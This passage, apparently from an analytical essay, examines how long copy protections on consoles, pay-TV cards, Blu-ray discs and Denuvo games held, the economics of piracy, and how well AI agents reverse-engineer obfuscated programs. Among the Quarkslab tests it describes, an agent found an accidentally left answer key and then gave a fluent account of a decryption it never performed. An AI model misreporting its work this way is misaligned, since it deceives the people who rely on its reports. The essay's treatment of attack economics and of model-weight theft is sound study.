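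The PlayStation 3 raises the same difficulty. Sony originally let owners install Linux on it, and its protection went unbroken for more than three years, much longer than that of its Microsoft rival. That fits the idea that hobbyists leave the protection alone when they have a legal way to run their own software. But a Hacker News commenter who agreed that Linux had delayed the break argued that hackers spent years attacking the system from inside Linux, where the barrier was strong, and overlooked an easier way in through the part of the system that ran games. If so, Linux support delayed the break more by misdirecting hackers' effort than by reducing it.

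A console with defences like the Xbox One's and sales like the PlayStation 4's would be a better test. Nintendo's Switch 2 is a candidate. One commenter on the same forum predicted that it would remain unbroken until 2035 because Nvidia had redesigned its chip to resist glitches.

### Pay television and the replaceable card

Satellite broadcasters faced a much larger and more commercial group of attackers, and they relied mainly on renewal. A satellite sends everybody the same scrambled signal, so the broadcaster has to control who can unscramble it. In the systems of the late 1980s and 1990s, which *Copyright and DRM* describes in detail, each subscriber had a set-top box and a smart card, a plastic card with a small chip inside. The work proceeded in four steps:

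1. The broadcaster sent short control messages along with the picture.
2. The box passed these messages to the card.
3. The card checked that the subscriber was entitled to the programme, then combined the messages with a secret master key to calculate a temporary key.
4. The box used the temporary key to unscramble the picture, and asked for a new one about every half second.

Broadcasters put the expensive unscrambling circuit in the box, which could last for years, and the secrets in a card that cost a few dollars. They divided the system this way so that they could replace just the card after someone broke the protection.

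Pirates extracted the secrets from genuine cards and sold clones. Broadcasters could respond by sending every subscriber a new card and then changing the signal so that only the new cards worked. This disabled all the clones at once, but pirates were usually selling copies of the new card within months. Broadcasters didn't want to swap cards more than once a year, because each new card cost several dollars and many subscribers paid less than $20 a month.

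Between card swaps, broadcasters used electronic countermeasures. They bought pirate cards and looked for any calculation in which a clone gave a different answer from a genuine card, or even just differed accidentally in timing. Then they broadcast a message that made every card perform that calculation while working out the temporary key. Only genuine cards got the right key, so the owners of clones lost the picture.

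Anderson points out the best time to cut off a pirate's customers was after the pirate had built up a large base of them. By then the pirate had driven out competitors, and a sudden blackout would ruin the pirate's reputation with future buyers. But a broadcaster that waited too long could face a pirate rich enough to keep attacking its system.

#### Cutting off one card among millions

One system, Eurocrypt, could also shut out a single card whose key had leaked. Suppose there are eight subscribers. Each card holds its own key, a second key shared with one neighbour, a third shared within a group of four, and the master key, which all eight have. If card 1's keys leak, the broadcaster has to give the other seven cards a new master key without using any key on card 1.

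The broadcaster sends the new master key to cards 5 to 8 in one message, encrypted with their group's key. It then sends card 2 a new pair key, encrypted with card 2's own key. Next it sends a new group key twice, once to card 2 encrypted with the new pair key and once to cards 3 and 4 encrypted with the key they share. Finally, it sends the new master key to cards 2, 3 and 4, encrypted with the new group key. That makes five messages for eight subscribers, and each doubling of the audience adds two more.

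The change therefore takes fewer than fifty messages for ten million subscribers. The broadcasts could carry about ten messages a second, so this would take around five seconds, while sending a separate message to each subscriber would take more than eleven days. But the broadcaster first has to find out which card leaked, and a pirate's clone that contains several subscribers' keys can keep working after losing any one of them.

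Renewal alone did not end piracy. In mid-1995 Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. The industry gained the upper hand after card makers built secret algorithms into the circuitry of the card's chip, so attackers had to trace thousands of tiny components instead of reading out a program. Only a handful of laboratories could still do this, and the industry hired many of them as consultants and watched the others. It also had the main commercial pirates jailed or sued out of business. One of them, Chris Cary, had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card.

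All of this protected only future broadcasts. Anyone who had recorded an unscrambled film could keep it or pass it on. Some pirates posted the temporary keys online so that other people could record the scrambled broadcast and unscramble it later. Broadcasters could tolerate this because subscribers were mostly paying for next week's football and films.

### AACS and the disc that cannot change

The studios behind HD DVD and Blu-ray wanted the same ability to shut out a compromised device, but they were selling discs, which nobody can alter after pressing. Their system, AACS, therefore put the revocation information on the discs themselves:

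1. Each licensed player contains a set of secret device keys.
2. Each disc carries a media key block, from which a player in good standing can use its device keys to extract a media key.
3. The player combines the media key with an identifier on the disc, and uses the result to unlock the film's own key.
4. The film's key decrypts the film.

If a player's keys leak, the licensing body issues a new media key block, and the leaked keys can't extract the media key from it. Studios press the new block onto later discs. Other players need no update because their keys still work. As in Eurocrypt, players share keys arranged in a tree, so the block doesn't have to list every player separately.

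The leaked keys still open every older disc, because those discs permanently carry the old block. In February 2007 hackers published a key that worked on all the discs then on sale. The licensing body got the makers of player software to distribute new keys and changed the block for future discs. In May, about when the first of the changed discs reached shops, hackers published a key that worked on those too. Renewal had worked as designed, but it protected the new discs for almost no time, because the replacement keys went into the same sort of PC software that attackers had already learned to search.

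Attackers could also avoid revocation by publishing only the keys to individual films. The first program for decrypting AACS discs, from December 2006, relied on these keys. A film's key doesn't show which player it came from, so the licensing body may not know what to revoke. Revocation also wouldn't protect that film, because its key is the same on every copy of that pressing and a decrypted copy needs no key.

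Pay television had two advantages over discs. A broadcaster could change its keys in seconds, while a studio had to wait for the next pressing. Broadcasters also sold a continuing supply of programmes, so a pirate whose card stopped working missed new ones every day, whereas someone with a decrypted film already had everything the studio was selling.

### Products that stay on the server

An online game goes further than renewal, because the customer never receives the whole product. The PC or console draws the pictures and reads the controls, but the company's servers run the shared world, connect the players and record what each player owns. Someone who copies the program still needs to connect to a server that can refuse them. To play without permission, they would have to write a substitute server, which takes far more work than removing a check, and then persuade other people to join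 it.

A periodic online check on a single-player game, like the one 2K Games added to its Denuvo titles, gives much weaker protection because the complete game is still on the customer's PC.

A film streaming service keeps its catalogue and accounts on its servers, so it can cut off a subscriber who stops paying. But viewers can still record any film as it plays, through the analog hole, so the server protects the subscription much better than any single film. Anderson describes managing streaming subscriptions as fairly straightforward compared with earlier efforts to protect discs and satellite broadcasts.

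Customers may need the vendor's server even when they have the entire program. Anderson recounts that running unlicensed business software came to seem crazy after Microsoft began its monthly security updates in 2003, because a company couldn't safely do without them. The licence check could still be beaten, but large firms stopped wanting to beat it, partly because they needed the updates and partly because software companies had sued several of them.

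### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Cases in its favour | Cases against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the hardware | Xbox One; later pay-TV cards | The first Xbox, Xbox 360 and Switch, all broken within ten months |
| Renewability | Flaws in the Xbox One's upper layers; disabled pay-TV clones | AACS, where a new key leaked within months |
| A needed online service | Online games; business software that needs updates | Streaming, where individual films still leak |
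| Removal of the motive | Xbox One after 2016; perhaps PlayStation 3 with Linux | Xbox One before 2016; attackers who want prestige |
| A small pool of skilled attackers | Later pay-TV cards; Denuvo from 2020 to 2025 | Xbox One and Denuvo, where one person or a small group was eventually enough |

The explanation with the clearest support is that sellers kept part of the product on a server. This works against skilled and motivated attackers because their copies don't contain that part. Only sellers whose product can be divided this way can use it.

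Hardware control and renewability depended on each other on the Xbox One, though they look like competing explanations in the table. Microsoft could force owners to accept fixes because the chip blocked older software. Otherwise, an owner could have kept a vulnerable version indefinitely. Without the fixes, the flaws that hackers found in the browser and elsewhere would have stayed open on every console. Because the console launched with both, we can't tell how much each contributed to the twelve years its protection lasted. AACS suggests that renewal achieves little when the new secret goes into a device that attackers can already read.

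Comparing the Xbox One with the PlayStation 4 doesn't isolate the effect of attackers' motive either. The PlayStation 4, which was hacked first, had the larger audience, but it also had a different security design. Either difference would explain the order.

The number of skilled attackers is the hardest explanation to test separately, because it depends on the other four. When pay-TV companies moved their secrets into the chip's circuitry, they made each attack harder and reduced the number of laboratories that could attempt one. They then hired some of those laboratories and prosecuted the pirates who paid for such work. Denuvo improved its software during the same years that most of its crackers disappeared. In both cases a shortage of attackers helped the protection last, but the sellers caused at least part of that shortage by making attacks harder.

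## What was the delay worth, and to whom?

A new PC game earns much of its money in the first weeks after release, when interest and price are highest. If copy protection keeps pirates out for those weeks, its later failure may cost the publisher very little. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure this in *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, published online in 2024 in the journal *Entertainment Computing*.

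Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo that went on sale on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Most publishers don't disclose sales. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he instead combined the number of new Steam user reviews with the average number of people playing, using player counts only for single-player games. These figures can show whether sales fell once a crack appeared, but not how many copies a game sold.

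Volckmann compared cracked games with similar uncracked ones. That comparison is fair only if the timing of cracks is close to random. If crackers tended to pick games whose sales were already fading, the crack would appear to cause a decline that was coming anyway. Volckmann looked for such patterns and found none, according to heise online's *Games*. Crackers didn't get to expensive or well-reviewed games any sooner than to others.

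WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his three main estimates: a crack in the release week costs a game about 20% of its total revenue, one after six weeks costs about 5%, and one after twelve weeks costs almost nothing. KitGuru reports that a game lost around 19% of its weekly revenue while a crack was available. These figures are consistent if sales fall quickly. A crack takes about a fifth of the revenue a game has yet to earn, and by week six only about a quarter of the total would be left to earn.

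Press accounts of the study differ on some details. Heise online gives an average loss of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks. Mein-MMO's *20 Percent* describes the loss as minimal after 28 days, which is hard to reconcile with a 5% loss two weeks later.

Denuvo usually outlasted the period in which it mattered. Mein-MMO reports that it held for about seven weeks on three quarters of the games and for five months on half of them. Volckmann therefore saw "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*) and suggested removing it after three months. KitGuru notes that most publishers who remove it wait about a year.

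The estimates are rougher than they look. A Steam review counts the same whether the reviewer paid full price at launch or bought the game on sale two years later. Quick cracks are also concentrated before 2020, so differences between quickly cracked and long-protected games may partly be differences between years.

Every game in Volckmann's sample had Denuvo, so he could measure what a publisher loses when Denuvo fails, but not the sales lost because some people avoid Denuvo games altogether. There may be quite a few such people, since research at the Rotterdam School of Management (RSM) suggested that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it, according to RSM's *Studie*. The comparison therefore doesn't support KitGuru's summary that games with Denuvo would earn 20% less in a world without DRM.

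### A half-life for the loss

Volckmann's figures can be turned into a simple formula. Let L0 be the share of revenue that a game loses if crackers break it on release, T the time its protection holds, and h the time in which the loss halves. A break at time T then costs:

L0 × 2^(−T/h)

With L0 at 20%, the loss has to fall to 5% by week six. That is two halvings in six weeks, so h is three weeks.

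| Protection holds for | Revenue lost | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 20% | 0% |
| 3 weeks | 10% | 50% |
| 6 weeks | 5% | 75% |
| 9 weeks | 2.5% | 87.5% |
| 12 weeks | 1.25% | About 94% |
| 13 weeks | About 1% | 95% |

To avoid 95% of the loss, the protection must hold until 2^(−T/h) equals 0.05. That takes about 4.3 half-lives, or 13 weeks.

This formula is an illustration fitted to two numbers. A straight line through the same two points would reach zero at week eight, and Volckmann's third estimate, almost nothing at week twelve, fits both the formula and the line. The formula is still useful for interpreting hold times because it separates the weeks that earned money from those that only made the hold time longer.

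For example, the copy protection on *Assassin's Creed Origins* lasted three months, which would have saved nearly all the revenue at risk, although the game is counted as a defeat for copy protection. The protection on *Dragon Age: Inquisition* lasted about two weeks, so by the same formula its publisher would still have lost around 13% of the game's revenue. If sales of *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* faded at the same rate, the last eleven months of its famous 424 days without a crack protected less than 1% of its revenue.

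Consoles are different because one lock protects many games, including unreleased ones. Each game starts losing value only when it is released, so a console maker needs the lock to hold for as long as it sells games for the machine. The half-life of a product's value also varies. A live football match loses most of its value overnight, while a business program may lose half its value in a year and would need more than four years of protection. Estimating the half-life of an AI model requires evidence about AI models.

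### Smaller losses, or none

Record companies dropped DRM at different times, which made it possible to test the effects of giving up protection. EMI removed DRM from its whole digital catalogue in 2007, and the other three major companies didn't finish until 2009. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, compared EMI's albums with similar albums that still had DRM, using data on 5,864 albums by 634 artists.

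Digital sales rose by 10% after record companies removed DRM. Albums that had been selling poorly gained 30%, and the top sellers gained nothing. Zhang thinks this is because sharing helps people discover music, whereas everybody already knows the hits. She tested this by looking at artists who had released albums through both EMI and another company. Their less popular albums at the other company also sold better, even though those albums still had DRM.

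EMI was the only company to make the change in 2007, so something else at EMI could explain part of the 10%. The difference between popular and obscure albums is more reliable, because Zhang found it by comparing EMI's albums with each other.

Her result doesn't contradict Volckmann's. Anyone could copy the same songs from an unprotected CD, so locking the downloads hardly delayed piracy while still inconveniencing buyers. But a newly released game has no unprotected version, unless the publisher makes a mistake like the one with *Rage 2*.

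A larger challenge came from a study that the European Commission ordered in January 2014. TorrentFreak's *EU Piracy Report Suppression Raises Questions Over Transparency* reports that the Commission spent €360,000 on the study and didn't release it until Julia Reda, a member of the European Parliament, obtained a copy. *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2015) surveyed nearly 30,000 internet users in six countries.

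Keen gamers tend to both buy and pirate more games, so purchases and piracy can rise together even if piracy reduces sales. The researchers therefore looked for traits that should affect how much someone pirates without directly affecting how much they buy, such as familiarity with internet terms. They used these traits to estimate the effect of piracy alone.

For games, van der Ende and colleagues estimated that every 100 illegal transactions led to 24 additional legal ones. They suggested that publishers might be converting pirates into customers by selling extra levels and bonuses. Using the same method, they estimated a loss of 27 legal transactions for films and television series, a loss of 38 for books and no change for music. But none of these results was robust, and they warned that failing to prove an effect doesn't mean there isn't one.

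ISFE, the European games industry's trade body, rejected the 24% figure for games. Its *Ecorys Analysis on the Impact of Copyright Infringement* (2018) pointed out that the researchers themselves had advised against attaching much significance to their estimates, and argued that they had ignored how online play and copy protection push people towards legal copies. ISFE cited a 2016 review by Danaher, Smith and Telang in which 22 of 25 studies found that piracy reduced revenue from legal sales. ISFE has an interest in that conclusion, and it gave no loss figure of its own, saying the effect varies too much between companies. Its criticism of the 24% figure is still sound, and the figure is too unreliable to support the claim that piracy helps games.

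The Commission's study did produce one firm result: across its sample, every ten illegal first viewings of recent hit films replaced four legal ones, which amounted to about 5% of sales. The researchers asked people which of 100 such films they had seen, and how. If someone watched five of one year's films legally and five illegally, then ten of the next year's films illegally, the five extra illegal viewings appear to have replaced five legal ones.

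Recent hit films are also the goods in that survey most similar to a newly released game. The questions about games covered everything a person had pirated in a year, including old titles with few sales left to lose. Volckmann's weekly estimates, Zhang's album results and the film result are all consistent with protection having some value for new and popular goods and very little for the rest.

### When an attack pays

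The attacker has a calculation of their own. Let F be the one-off cost of finding a break, m the per-copy cost and N the number of users. An attack pays when:

total gain over N users > F + N × m

If each user gains g, this becomes N > F / (g − m), as long as g is larger than m. If m is larger than g, no number of users makes the attack worthwhile.

*Trusted Computing, Peer-to-Peer Distribution, and The Economics of Pirated Entertainment* (Schechter, Greenstadt and Smith, 2004) similarly separates the cost of extracting a work from the cost of distributing it. It argues that the entertainment industry had to keep distribution expensive, because somebody would always manage the extraction. It also warns that "trusted computing", hardware meant to make PCs more resistant to tampering, could help pirates by making file-sharing networks safer and more reliable, which would lower m.

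The figures below are invented, and assume games that sell for $60.

| Attack | One-off cost (F) | Cost per user (m) | Gain per user (g) | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | $50,000 | $1 | $60 | 848 |
| Bypass, using a known method | $500 | $40 | $60 | 26 |
| Soldered console modification, one copied game | $50,000 | $600 | $60 | Never pays |
| Soldered console modification, twenty copied games | $50,000 | $600 | $1,200 | 84 |

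For a crack, m is tiny because the cracker's work is already in the file, whereas every user of a bypass has to set it up. The security risk that the first hypervisor releases posed to players' PCs also counts towards m, even though it isn't a payment. A bypass can therefore be worth making for very few users and still cost the publisher less than a crack would, because many people won't go to the trouble of using it.

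A soldered modification can't be distributed over a network, so each owner has to pay for parts and labour and risk ruining the console. Microsoft's $600 target for the Xbox One relied on this. A high m deters someone who wants one game, since buying it is the better option, but it is much less effective against heavy users, because wanting twenty games is a reason to pay for the modification.

Many people did use modified consoles when m was lower. In the 2014 survey by van der Ende and colleagues, 16% of respondents had played on a "chipped" console, nearly as many as the 18% who had illegally downloaded or streamed a game. Some of the 16% presumably played on somebody else's console, since one modified console can serve a whole household.

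The formula adds up everybody's gains, but the person who bears F may not receive them. The pay-television pirate Chris Cary had to earn back the cost of reverse-engineering Sky's card by selling clones. A hobbyist who gives a crack away gets only prestige, but may enjoy the work that the formula counts as a cost. Lawsuits can raise F for such people by adding the risk of damages. They have much less effect on cracks already in circulation, for which F has already been incurred and m is close to zero.

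### The darknet and cheap streaming

The claim that one leaked copy supplies everyone depends on m being that low. Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" for all the ways people pass copies around, from lending a friend a disc to file-sharing networks. They listed five things it needs: a way to get new works in, a network to carry them, devices to play them, a way to search for them and somewhere to store them. Copy protection interferes only with the first, so at best it delays a leak.

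Lawsuits had mostly targeted the way users searched for files. Napster's users kept the music on their own computers, but the company ran the index, so a court could order it to block songs. As the library shrank, users left. Gnutella, a later network, had no central index to shut down, but a small fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could identify them. If all such networks closed, Biddle and colleagues expected friends to keep swapping files privately. Most people belong to several circles of friends, so popular works would still spread from one to the next.

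The value of copy protection therefore depends on how easily copies spread. Biddle and colleagues reasoned that even weak protection works well if copies can't leave small, isolated groups, and that the most sophisticated protection is useless if a copy reaches everyone instantly. In 2002, film files were still so large that only determined people downloaded them instead of renting the film for a few dollars. Faster connections have since removed most of the download delay.

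"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" also argued that a locked song costs more than a pirated one and is a worse product, because the pirated one has no restrictions. It advised sellers to compete on convenience and low cost, and suggested that a shop would probably earn more from unlocked files. Piracy was less of a threat to companies that sold to businesses, because businesses mostly try to stay legal.

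Legal streaming services later competed in that way. The University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law and the research firm Ecorys surveyed nearly 35,000 people in 13 countries for the *Global Online Piracy Study*. It reports that the share of European internet users who sometimes pirated fell between 2014 and 2017, most of all for music, films and series, while spending on legal content rose.

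That supports the advice about convenience, although a survey like this can't separate the effect of cheap services from other causes, such as tougher enforcement. It also counts against the gloomier reading of the darknet argument, in which free copies leave sellers with nothing, because many people paid even though they could still find free copies.

The advice to drop protection did less well. It worked for music downloads, as Zhang's results show, but video streaming services kept their encryption and still grew. Subscribers seem to tolerate encryption they never notice, and it probably also helps that a subscription doesn't promise them a file to keep.

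Video piracy has persisted. In the 2014 survey, only 21% of people who had pirated a film or series said they would have paid the market price for the last one, compared with 51% for music and 55% for games. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of piracy on the messaging service Telegram, estimated $8.17 billion in potential lost revenue on American productions alone. The estimate assumes that one in a hundred views of a post led to somebody watching the video, and that each such viewer was a lost sale. If only four in ten were lost sales, the rate van der Ende and colleagues found for recent hit films, the total would be about $3.3 billion. Doubling or halving the assumed share of views that led to watching would also double or halve the total.

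### What honest customers paid

Publishers get the money that delaying piracy saves, but everyone who buys the product has to put up with the copy protection. Someone who bought a song from Apple's iTunes shop in 2003 could put it on any iPod in the household, but Zhang notes that moving it between computers was harder. People who pirated the song didn't face this restriction. Biddle and colleagues recalled that programs requiring a dongle lost sales to unprotected rivals, and that some customers refused to upgrade to a newer version because it was copy-protected.

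Buyers of Denuvo games have repeatedly complained about poor performance. Tom's Hardware reports that publishers typically dismiss these complaints. Buyers can also lose access to their games when Denuvo's servers are unreachable, as some did in November 2021.

Sony BMG's 2005 CDs did more serious damage. Their copy-protection program, XCP, hid every file whose name began with a certain prefix, so malware written by others could hide by using the same prefix. Some malware did so within days of XCP's public discovery. The company's first web-based removal tool opened another security hole. People who had pirated the same albums as ordinary music files never received the program, so in this respect their copies were safer than the CDs.

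Nobody has added up these costs across all buyers, but Volckmann's estimate gives a benchmark for them. If protection on a $60 game prevents the full 20% loss, it is worth $12 to the publisher for each copy sold. If the average buyer would pay more than $12 to be rid of it, the protection costs buyers more than it earns the publisher. Most buyers of a game that runs well would surely pay much less, but some people who played a Sony BMG disc on their PC would have paid more.

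Keeping the protection in place becomes less valuable after launch. Under the three-week half-life, it is worth at most about 60 cents per copy by week 13, but buyers still have to put up with it for as long as they play the game.

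## Does AI make protections cheaper to break?

Many of the hold times above come from years when very few people could break these protections. Even in spring 2026, tbreak described voices38 as the only cracker still focused on fully removing Denuvo from newer games. If anyone can now rent similar skill from an AI company, a protection that lasted for years because nobody capable had taken the time to break it might last only days.

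The scarce skill is reverse engineering, working out what a program does from the machine code customers receive, without the source code. Developers hinder it with obfuscation, which rewrites code so that it still works but is hard to understand. One method adds branches that never run. For example, a program might multiply a whole number by the one just below it and take a certain branch only if the result is odd. The result is always even, but an analyst who misses this will waste time studying that branch.

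Flattening cuts a program into pieces and routes them all through one central switch, which hides the order they run in. Virtualisation translates code into instructions for an imaginary processor, and a small imitation of that processor ships with the program. *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) notes that undoing virtualisation takes a lot of expertise and time. Its automated tool did better than earlier public ones on samples protected with VMProtect, the product Ubisoft added to *Assassin's Creed Origins*.

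An AI agent is a language model that can run software tools and choose its next step from the results. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a paper by Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues for a February 2026 security workshop, describes an agent analyzing a protected program in a loop. The agent collects evidence, for instance by running the program under a debugger. It then forms a hypothesis about what the code does and picks the next test. Human analysts work much the same way, but a customer can run many agents at once, overnight.

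### How well agents get past obfuscation

In early 2025, AI models were bad at undoing software protections. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi, 2025) tested commercial models from March of that year on one short function protected in several ways. Some models undid a single technique without help, but every model failed against three combined. All three researchers worked for Promon, which sells software protection. Their result was probably accurate for those models, but it was soon out of date.

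In December 2025, Nishizaka and colleagues at the security firm Ricerca Security tested newer agents on 24 puzzles from that year's hacking contests. Each puzzle had a secret hidden in a program, and the agents got up to three attempts at each. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 solved 15, and Codex running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 14. Taking away the decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into something like source code, made little difference, and Claude Code solved two more puzzles without it. Protections designed to confuse decompilers may therefore do little to stop agents.

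The agents' strengths differed from people's. All three agents solved a disguised pipe puzzle that only about 2% of the contest teams had solved. But none solved a puzzle built on modified open-source software, which 3.5% of teams had solved. The human solvers could compare the program with the public original, while the agents kept assuming it was the standard version. The agents also trusted planted clues, lost track of earlier evidence and stuck with plans that weren't working.

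Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* measured what this kind of work costs. In April 2026, the lab's researchers used Tigress, an academic obfuscation tool, to protect a small password-checking program in different ways, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password. Two of the 22 versions hung, and the model solved 8 of the other 20. The unprotected version cost $0.43 and took under two minutes, while a virtualised one cost $6 and took 25 minutes. The model solved none of the seven versions with the heaviest combinations of techniques. When the researchers turned up the settings on six protected versions it had already solved, it solved all six again, though one cost 4.5 times as much.

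Elastic let the model read the program but not run it. Crackers run the games they attack, so an agent with a full set of tools could probably have done more than these failures suggest.

Quarkslab, a security company that builds such protections, removed that restriction in tests it published in August 2026. A customer had told the company that AI had made obfuscation useless. Quarkslab hid pieces of text in progressively hardened programs and gave Claude Code 80 minutes to recover them, mostly with Opus 4.6 and later with Opus 5. The agent either extracted and ran the routine that decrypted the text or ran the program in an emulator, without ever untangling the obfuscated code.

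Quarkslab concluded that obfuscation isn't broken and still multiplies an attacker's costs. However, it chose the 80-minute limit because agents at the time took about 45 minutes on average to recover text from protected code. Bypassing a protection hurts a publisher just as much as taking it apart.

Some of the successes were also false. In one run, the agent found an answer key that Quarkslab had accidentally left in the workspace, then returned the right text with a fluent account of a decryption it had never performed. Claims that an AI cracked a protection therefore need evidence of how it did so.

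#### Larger programs and newer models

All of these tests used small programs. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wanted programs that were closer to commercial software and that no model could have seen in training. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, averaging about 17,000 lines of code, and 44 protection techniques. From these they built 262 versions with six tasks each. Columbia University led the work, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It doesn't come from companies that sell protection, but AI developers have an interest in how their models score.

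Counting only runs that produced a gradable result, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully solved 82% of the versions, compared with 31% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for the still earlier GPT-5.5. Astra also cost less than either, at an average of $13.50 per version, and took 18 minutes on average.

Protection still stopped most models. It cut Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 of six tasks to 0.32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but each task it completed on a protected program cost 1.5 times as much. Spending more didn't make up for a weaker model. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), which reported results before Astra's were available, found that the most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never cracked.

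The AI companies also ran their models without safeguards or spending limits. Astra fully solved 88% of the versions on a single attempt, and at least one of four attempts succeeded on 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82% and 98%. Both companies have since released newer models. The four-attempt figures are relevant only if somebody can tell which attempt worked, and the researchers used a private grader for that. A cracker can at least start the game to see whether it runs, but some protections delay their checks, so a faulty crack may fail hours later.

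These results don't show that Astra could crack a new commercial game for $13.50. Large commercial programs can have hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, and larger programs can cost much more to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every unprotected version of a 1,100-line compression program for about $0.90 each, but a full-sized one cost about $31. A cracker also has to produce a copy that works on other people's machines, which Spence and colleagues didn't test.

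### Who can attack now

AI may increase the number of capable attackers more than it helps the best ones. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) watched 24 novices and 24 experts analyse two programs each, with AI help on one, chosen at random. The researchers measured each participant's rate by grading their written explanation and dividing the score by the time taken. AI help raised the novices' rate by about 98%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts' own rate didn't change significantly.

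The participants used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, as assistants rather than agents, and the programs were short and not obfuscated. AI helped experts mainly with standard, publicly described algorithms. On two custom algorithms, experts took longer with AI than without it. Copy protection contains a lot of custom code, so novices attacking it with those models would probably have gained less.

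Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* describes a similar effect on real malware. An expert had spent three weeks analysing a program called fast16. With Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as assistants, a less experienced analyst could do the job in 8–10 hours. Models working alone produced a plausible but wrong explanation. Knowing what the expert had found may have made the second analysis easier.

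The attacker's formula shows where cheaper skill matters. An attack pays with more than F / (g − m) users, where F is the one-off cost, g the gain per user and m the cost per user. Suppose AI cuts F by nine tenths for a $60 game. The figures are invented:

| Protection | One-off cost before AI | One-off cost with AI | Cost per user | Users needed before | Users needed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
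| Simple disc check | $100 | $10 | $1 | 2 | 1 |
| Heavy obfuscation | $50,000 | $5,000 | $1 | 848 | 85 |
| Soldered console modification, one copied game | $50,000 | $5,000 | $600 | Never pays | Never pays |

The disc check was already worth breaking for almost anyone. AI now makes it worthwhile to attack heavily obfuscated software with a few hundred potential pirates, such as a specialist engineering program. The console modification still isn't worthwhile, because AI hasn't lowered the cost per user.

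A popular game has far more than 848 potential pirates, so it was worth cracking at either price. Many such games were protected by a shortage of crackers, which the formula leaves out. Suppose publishers release 60 protected games a year and two crackers each need a month per game. They can crack 24, and the other 36 stay unbroken no matter how many players want them. Ten newcomers who need two months per game with AI help would have time to crack another 60 a year, more than the 36 left. They would make no difference to disc checks, which were already easy to beat.

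Denuvo's long hold times between 2020 and 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the future, because it faced few crackers in those years. The Xbox One's protection, which held for twelve years, is a better guide because it depended partly on the physical work needed on every console. Online games keep some of their code on a server, so an agent never receives that code and can't analyse it.

AI companies can also limit access to this skill. In the publicly available setting, Astra often refused the work on security grounds, even though the researchers were asking it to find hidden features rather than remove copy protection. It produced gradable results for only 181 of the 262 versions, and for none of the games. Such refusals make it harder for a casual pirate to break protections, but they depend on every company with a capable model enforcing them.

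### Has AI cracked a commercial protection?

No well-documented case from 2026 shows AI breaking a commercial copy protection. Van der Sar attributes that year's defeats of Denuvo to the hypervisor bypasses and to voices38's "old-school cracks".

Crackers have little reason to disclose their tools, so AI may have played a part that nobody has reported. Voices38 cracked games faster in the summer of 2026, which could be due to AI help, but also to practice or reusing work from the many Denuvo games they had already cracked. Denuvo's collapse that spring isn't evidence for or against AI making protections easier to break.

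### What defenders gain

Sellers can use the same agents to attack their own products before release, as Spence and colleagues did while building their test programs. In one early version, an agent found a hidden feature by searching the file for readable text, because the programmers had left the feature's internal name in it. They removed the name and added an automatic check that rejects any later build with a similar leak.

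Elastic Security Labs used a similar cycle to develop new obfuscation in a week. One copy of Opus 4.6 wrote the protection, another attacked it, and the researchers used the attacker's written reasoning to decide what to fix. One design scattered a password check across 20 of 3,000 functions. The attacking model solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, because all 3,000 functions ended in the same pattern of instructions and one search found them all. For the second version, the generator chose at random among 11 ways of writing that pattern and put decoys between the real steps, and the model failed after 46 minutes and $8.83.

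A seller could run such a generator for every build, so that the details a cracker learned from one game wouldn't apply to the next. That would make each new release harder to crack the first time. It wouldn't have stopped the hypervisor bypass, which didn't alter the game's code. Elastic tested only against a model that couldn't run the program, and its researchers thought a skilled person would beat another of their designs in under five minutes.

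Quarkslab recommends making failure hard to notice. A program can mix the result of its emulator check into its decryption key, so that an attacker using an emulator gets plausible but wrong data rather than seeing the program stop. Agents that accept the first plausible answer are especially vulnerable to this. But a false alarm on an honest customer's PC would make the program misbehave without explanation.

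Before release, a seller can test a program's protection only against the models available at the time. Once customers have the program, attackers can try again with every new model. This hardly matters for a game that earns most of its money in the first weeks. But a product that has to stay protected for several years will face much stronger models than its protection was tested against, unless the seller can keep replacing that protection.

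## Are weights on a developer's servers safer than a game on a customer's disk?

Weights on a developer's servers are safer than a game on a customer's disk against almost all the kinds of people who have broken copy protection. The developer never hands over the file, can watch for intruders and can change its defences at any time. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's newest model from its own servers.

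The most capable states are the exception, and no game ever had to withstand them. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no facility in 2025 could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority operation by such a state.

### What changes when the attacker has no copy

Someone attacking a game can fail as often as they like. Breaking the Xbox One took millions of runs, and the console had no alarm to alert Microsoft. On a company's network, any failed attempt may expose the intruder. The company can then cut off the account, fix the flaw and call the police.

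| | Game on a customer's disk | Weights on a developer's server |
|---|---|---|
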